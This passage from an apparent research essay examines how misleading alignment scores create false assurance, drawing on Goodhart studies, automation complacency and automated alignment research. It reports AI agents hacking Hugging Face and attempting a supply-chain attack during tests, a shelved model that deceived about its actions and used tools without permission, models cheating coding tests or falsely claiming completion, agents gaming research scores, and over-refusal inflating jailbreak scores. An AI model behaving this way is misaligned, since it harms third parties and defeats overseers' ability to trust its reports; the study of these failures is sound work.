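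### Effort that follows the score

A misleading score can also do harm by leading a laboratory to put money and researchers into the wrong methods. Suppose the honesty laboratory has the money to develop only one of two methods. The first would raise the honesty score by three points a year without making the assistant any more honest. The second would raise it by one point a year, and that point would reflect a real gain in honesty. If the laboratory chooses by score, it will pick the first method and miss that real gain every year.

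The size of this harm depends on what else the laboratory could have done. If the second method didn't exist, choosing the first would waste money but wouldn't delay any progress. The harm also grows the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, because the laboratory may train its staff and build its tools around a method that doesn't work.

In a small example from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment, a laboratory that chose its training method by proxy score would have adopted the KL penalty, which brought no measurable gain in gold score. Kwa and colleagues argue that the KL penalty can't fully explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has, given the kinds of error the penalty lets through. A developer who believes it does may spend years refining the penalty and neglect whatever else is preventing failure.

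Schools provide stronger evidence that scores redirect effort, because teachers shifted time towards the topics that state tests emphasized. AI developers also respond to scores, at least to bad ones. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (*The Wall Street Journal*) that OpenAI dropped a model in September 2026 after poor alignment results and said it would concentrate on making future models safer.

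A misleadingly good score should draw attention away from an unsolved problem. A company that already gets credit for an honest assistant has less reason to pay for real improvements. This effect is plausible but would be hard to measure, because the main loss is research that nobody did.

### Weaker oversight

Harm from weaker oversight is easier to calculate. Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's answers contains a harmful mistake, both before and after honesty training. Reviewers check half of the answers and catch 80% of the mistakes in those they check. After the score rises, the laboratory decides the assistant needs less supervision and has reviewers check only 10% of the answers.

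| Per million answers | Half checked | One in ten checked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mistakes made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes that reviewers catch | 400 | 80 |
| Mistakes that reach users | 600 | 920 |

About 50% more mistakes now reach users, although the assistant hasn't changed. The laboratory may not notice, because its records show that reviewers caught 80 mistakes instead of 400. A manager who looked only at that number would conclude that mistakes had fallen by 80% and might reduce checking further. To avoid this, the laboratory has to track the share of checked answers that contain mistakes, which stays the same in this example.

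People may also check less carefully without anyone deciding they should. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and much of the research concerns aircraft and control rooms, where someone has to notice a machine's rare failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people in a flight simulation steer, manage fuel and supervise an automatic system meant to detect and fix engine faults. People whose system was equally reliable throughout missed far more of its failures than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. People whose only job was to supervise the automation did it well.

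In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and isn't cured by simple practice. Telling reviewers to be careful may therefore achieve little if they also have a long queue of other work.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* cites this review to support an idea it calls "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the independent evidence justifies. Ordinary use can widen the gap because serious failures are rare. If one answer in 1,000 contains a harmful mistake, someone who reads 200 answers has an 82% chance of seeing none. The paper also cites studies in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations and explanations didn't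 reliably help them judge when to trust the system. It suggests that people responsible for important decisions should have to justify them in their own words. The argument relies on other people's studies, and the paper doesn't measure how large calibration debt is in practice.

The flight experiment only partly supports the claim that a score can weaken oversight. Its participants grew complacent while watching a machine work, whereas an AI developer may relax because of a number in a report. A number could have a weaker effect than daily experience, or a stronger one if managers use it to cut the time for checking. An experiment that gave reviewers the same AI outputs with different safety scores would test the effect of the score directly.

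An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows the harm that weak oversight can cause. During testing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't learn of the hack until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards as part of the test procedure, and later concluded that they would have prevented the incident. The incident doesn't show that a score weakened oversight, because OpenAI turned the safeguards off to test the models, not because it thought they were safe.

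### If true utility is flat, why is anyone worse off?

Releasing a model with flat true utility can add danger, even though the model is no worse than its base model, because people may use the two differently. Developers run training partly to make a model fit for uses they wouldn't allow the base model. For example, the honesty laboratory might have let the untrained assistant draft emails for a person to approve, then let the trained one send them by itself. The trained assistant would lie as often as before, but nobody would check its emails before they reached customers.

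The harm a model can do also depends on how much access it has. AISI's *Incident Report* describes cyber tests in which agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were disabled. According to the institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, there were 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, an agent created a GitHub account and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI granted the access deliberately, for testing, so this isn't a case of false assurance. But the same agents couldn't have contacted any real person from a sealed test environment.

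The model may also have become more capable during the same training. OpenAI says of Astra that a model with advanced cyber skills could do damage if it were misaligned, even without a malicious user, and therefore has to meet a very high standard of alignment, both during development inside the company and at release. In the decision model, a more capable system might raise the loss from an unsafe release from 4 to 9. The developer would then need 90% confidence instead of 80%, so the same level of safety might no longer be enough. Even real progress in alignment can fall short. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half.

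In practice, developers measure properties narrower than true utility (V), such as how often a model lies or breaks rules. These can stay flat while the consequences of each failure get worse. True utility has arguably fallen in that case, because a good definition of V would include the damage a system can do. If V covers everything that matters, including how people will use the system, then flat V leaves nobody worse off.

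### When developers hold back

The decision model also assumes that the developer relies on one score alone, but real developers have other evidence and protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists isolated test environments, alignment tests, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. Good safeguards can make a misleading score harmless. If they reduce the loss from an unsafe release from 4 to 1, the developer needs only 50% confidence that the system is safe, and releasing it at 60% is right with or without the test. The score can still cause harm if the developer relaxes those safeguards because of it.

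Developers also sometimes decide against a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) also reports the decision. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was worse in two respects. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

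The decision was costly. Jackson notes that it came just before OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expects people to dismiss the decision as a way of attracting interest, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The case is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always determine whether a model is released, and that a model can fail OpenAI's alignment tests. Zeff describes it as a rare case among major developers, so it doesn't show that others would do the same.

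Within a month, OpenAI released one model that did well on its alignment tests and shelved another that did badly, which suggests that these results influence what the company releases. Beliefs about safety also seem to affect the pace of development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. The article doesn't show that Anthropic's confidence was misplaced, but the company's decision not to slow down depended on that confidence being justified.

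GPT-6.1 Astra is weak evidence that developers will catch a misleading score, because it failed its tests. In the decision model, a failed test lowers the developer's confidence from 60% to about 9%, so holding the system back is easy to justify. False assurance arises when an unsafe system passes, and a company that takes its tests seriously will then be more inclined to release it.

OpenAI has said that it will build future versions on the same base model while it works on the faults, Jackson reports. If a later version does better on the same tests, the company will have to work out whether the model has improved or only its scores have. Passing after several attempts is weaker evidence of safety than passing at once. Suppose an unsafe system has only a 20% chance of passing, and a developer keeps revising it without making it any safer. If the results are independent, the system has a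 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A safe system is almost certain to pass by then, so learning only that a system passed within five attempts should raise the developer's confidence that it is safe from 60% to just 69%, which isn't enough for release. A developer who treated the successful attempt as if it were the first would arrive at 88%.

### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

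Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean only that optimization brings no gain, but the name can make a flat result seem more closely linked to serious harm than it is. One example they cite of a faulty reward is a program that got a high score in a racing video game without completing the course, a failure that hurt nobody.

In AI policy, a catastrophe usually means large-scale death or destruction. OpenAI's threshold for systemic risk is a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's other main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently.

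A flat result leads to a disaster of that size only if the system has the capability and access to cause one. Something must also set it off, such as a malicious user or the system's own pursuit of a goal, and the remaining safeguards must fail. The agents in AISI's cyber tests had internet access and tried to attack real targets, but didn't succeed. Some systems may now be capable enough. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

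A developer also needs stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. If releasing an unsafe system would lose 1,000 instead of 4, the developer would need to be 99.9% confident that the system was safe. One passed test could raise its confidence from 60% to that level only if it believed that unsafe systems pass about once in 700 attempts. A developer who understood the stakes would find it hard to believe that a test was that good. A misleading score could therefore lead to disaster in this way only if the developer enormously overrated the test or failed to realize how much damage the system could do.

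## Does using AI to do alignment research make false assurance more likely?

When AI agents do alignment research, developers may end up optimizing the research for how good it looks. An overrated research result can have wider effects than an overrated chatbot answer, which misleads one reader, because the result can influence how a laboratory trains and tests its next model.

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Kwa and Thomas considered a simple version of this, in which someone samples random documents of 10,000 bits, roughly a page of text, and keeps only those that people rate extremely highly as plans for aligning AI. True utility V is the plan's quality, the proxy score U is its rating, and X is the raters' error. If X is independent of V, the earlier results apply, and very strong selection finds better plans only if rating errors aren't much heavier-tailed than quality. Nobody knows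 how heavy the tail of quality is, so Kwa and Thomas recommend aiming for light-tailed errors.

They doubt that error and quality are independent. A complicated plan is likely to have larger effects, good or bad, and is also harder to rate, so the plans that could do the most good or harm may have the largest rating errors.

### Is judging a plan easier than writing one?

Kwa and Thomas connect their model to a disagreement among alignment researchers. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike expect people to get useful alignment research from AI because judging a proposal is much easier than producing one. John Wentworth doubts that people can judge proposals well enough.

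Leike told 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he gives the example of NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they made the same decision 77% of the time.

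That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted about a quarter of papers at random would agree about 62% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since reviewers can share mistakes just as AI judges do.

Leike accepts that evaluation becomes harder when someone is trying to fool the evaluator, or when it isn't safe to run code to see what it does. He also concedes that optimizing any measure of alignment research too far will produce work that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed, though he thinks some measures can still be useful for a while. He points out that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, human researchers would have a problem too, because someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else.

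In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth expects alignment work that people delegate to AI to have the same problem as household goods. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any chair, keyboard or fridge at home would reveal faults that weren't obvious but were worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these faults because buyers don't know what to look for.

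Some readers objected that it is still easier to tell whether a chair is comfortable than to build one. Wentworth replied that if even one property is both essential to survival and hard to check, people can't safely delegate the work. Both sides can be right, because checking work can be much easier than doing it and still not be reliable enough.

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is sound, and reviewers approve 90% of sound proposals and 1% of flawed ones. Only about 8% of the proposals they approve are sound. For half to be sound, they could approve no more than about one in 1,100 flawed proposals. Rejecting sound proposals matters less, because agents can always write more. If reviewers approved only 10% of sound proposals but just one in 10,000 flawed ones, half of the proposals they approved would still be sound.

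The answer also depends on the kind of research. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but that conceptual research is harder to evaluate because often all people can do is think about it. Some claims also take much longer to test than to make. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but testing whether it is healthy would take years. The same is true of a claim that a model will stay honest throughout years of use.

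### Mistakes that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that automated research could lead a developer to deploy a dangerously misaligned model even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. In the paper's scenario, each generation of agents helps study the next, and this research produces an "overall safety assessment", which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model and uses it to study its successor.

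Producing the estimate requires what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people reliably get it right. Judging what an honesty test result implies about a model's behaviour in untested situations is much harder. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on proxies and judge how informative each one is.

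Human scientists also misjudge evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a new theory led them to give up the idea. That mistake did little harm even though it lasted for decades, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned model before anyone found the error.

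Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to catch than people's:

- Training agents for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
- Agents may use arguments that people can't follow.
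- Agents with the same weights and training data tend to be wrong together.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to rush, and connections between results become harder to see.

Training for approval can improve an agent's papers and still make false assurance more likely. Suppose each paper contains ten mistakes and reviewers would notice eight. Training against their comments might remove those eight and leave two. The papers would be better, but they would look flawless, and reviewers would no longer see the mistakes that might have made them look harder. The number of hidden mistakes grows only if training also teaches agents to disguise their errors. Something like this happened in the 2024 experiment on misled judges, where the trained model wrote programs that people found harder to check.

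Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks to show that current models make mistakes of this kind. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. But people caught these failures, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their claim that reviewers will miss more errors in AI research than in human research is plausible but has not been measured.

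### Sound papers, unsound conclusion

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every paper it relies on is sound. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each report a test that the model passed. A safe model would pass every test, and a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each one. If the results were independent, a scheming model would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, and the developer could lower its estimate of the probability of scheming to about 0.02%.

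Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is, a scheming model would pass every test. The probability of scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Ten more papers based on the theory would barely reduce it, just as more tests of the same kind couldn't fix the honesty laboratory's safety case.

People can easily spot that two papers use the same technique, but other connections between papers are harder to find and can appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

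Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for these judgements. One is to train them on related tasks that are easier to check. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. Researchers who can't judge its new tests also can't tell whether the training worked.

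The other approach, scalable oversight, breaks a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can check. In a debate, two agents argue for opposite answers until a person can settle the question by judging a single point. But some of the smaller judgements may still be too hard, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Existing methods also combine the smaller judgements like steps in a logical proof, whereas a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

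Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing better methods on problems with known answers, such as research that people completed after an agent's training data ends. They also propose having agents hide errors in a collection of papers to see which errors reviewers miss, an experiment that would supply some of the evidence their argument lacks.

### Ten failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested automated research on problems that already have benchmarks, so that progress wouldn't depend on open-ended human judgement. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods for a small open model and sharing their results.

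On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

Share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean multiplies the shares together and takes the corresponding root, so a method that closes 60% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scores zero.

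The gains carried over to several tests that the agents hadn't optimized. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the untrained model in almost all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and questions another model over several turns. These results count against the idea that optimizing an alignment score usually achieves nothing.

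Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the top scorer would look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. The top scorer of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would look only 1.0 standard deviations better. Chen and colleagues warn of this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

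They also warn that their tests are only proxies for how a model would behave in use, and that they didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training. The methods also lowered all ten selected models' scores for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These models still passed the check on general capability because its samples were too small to rule out chance as the cause of the drops.

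### When a higher score brought no gain

Using several benchmarks was important. When Chen and colleagues had a team optimize a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the winning method closed 71% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2% and −12%, so it made the model worse on the second. Three teams each optimized a single jailbreak benchmark and raised their score on it, but their winning methods had almost no average effect on benchmarks they hadn't optimized. In each case, a developer who saw only the optimized score would have had false assurance.

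Even with several benchmarks, the optimized score didn't always track the audit results. For each of two failures, the researchers ranked the methods by optimized score, then audited four of them. Lower audit scores are safer.

| Method's rank on the optimized score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
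| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive score, which should have meant an improvement, but its model did worse in the audit than the untrained one. The top-ranked methods did no measurably better than the middle-ranked ones on deception, and only slightly better on prompt injection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that four methods per failure are too few to show whether progress stops at the middle of the ranking.

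Making a model refuse more requests, including harmless ones, was an easy way to raise some of these scores. On one jailbreak benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for this reason had closed 80% of the gap, while the methods they accepted had closed 29%. The researchers caught the problem because they had anticipated it and checked for it.

Researchers in an earlier experiment didn't foresee how agents would cheat. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They measured the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning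 existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

The agents had optimized this score on judgements of chat answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that on other tasks the best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code, the latter about twice the human result. Another top method scored 0.75 for mathematics but made performance on code worse.

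The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, while another had reached 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the best method would have worked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that the poor result came from how they extracted the model's judgements.

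Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it used that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Agents also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

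Some shortcuts also worked on test data that the researchers had set aside to be unfamiliar. The harder mathematics and coding problems had the same exploitable patterns as the training problems, so a method could pass the test without learning anything more general. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

Developers may be tempted to turn their best independent test into a training target. In a later part of their study, Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model's alignment score in Petri audits reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This was impressive for only 2,400 training examples, but the agents had optimized the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

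### What a proof can settle

Formal mathematical proofs can be judged much more reliably, because a computer can check every step. The checker makes almost no errors about whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, so a proof that passes is almost certainly valid, however hard agents searched for one it would accept. Kwa and Thomas give formal proofs as an example of excellent work that may be easier to judge than ordinary work.

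One reader of Wentworth's post suggested requiring AI systems to supply proofs with their alignment research. A comment on the same post uses the example of buying a fridge to explain why this is difficult. You could check the reasoning in an AI system's proof that one fridge was best for you according to your long-term values, but you might not understand those values well enough to know whether the proof described them correctly.

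Most safety claims are hard to prove. To prove that an assistant is honest, for example, researchers would need a mathematical definition of honesty and an accurate description of how the assistant behaves with its users. Engineers can define some narrower properties precisely, such as that a program never writes outside one folder. Proving that would help contain an agent, but wouldn't show whether the agent reports its work truthfully.

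Theorem 4 of *Catastrophic Goodhart* is missing an independence condition. No proof of the theorem as printed could pass a proof checker, so an attempt to formalize it would have exposed the gap. But even a perfect proof of the corrected theorem couldn't show that a real reward model's errors are independent of true utility. Researchers would still have to measure the errors to find out whether they are.
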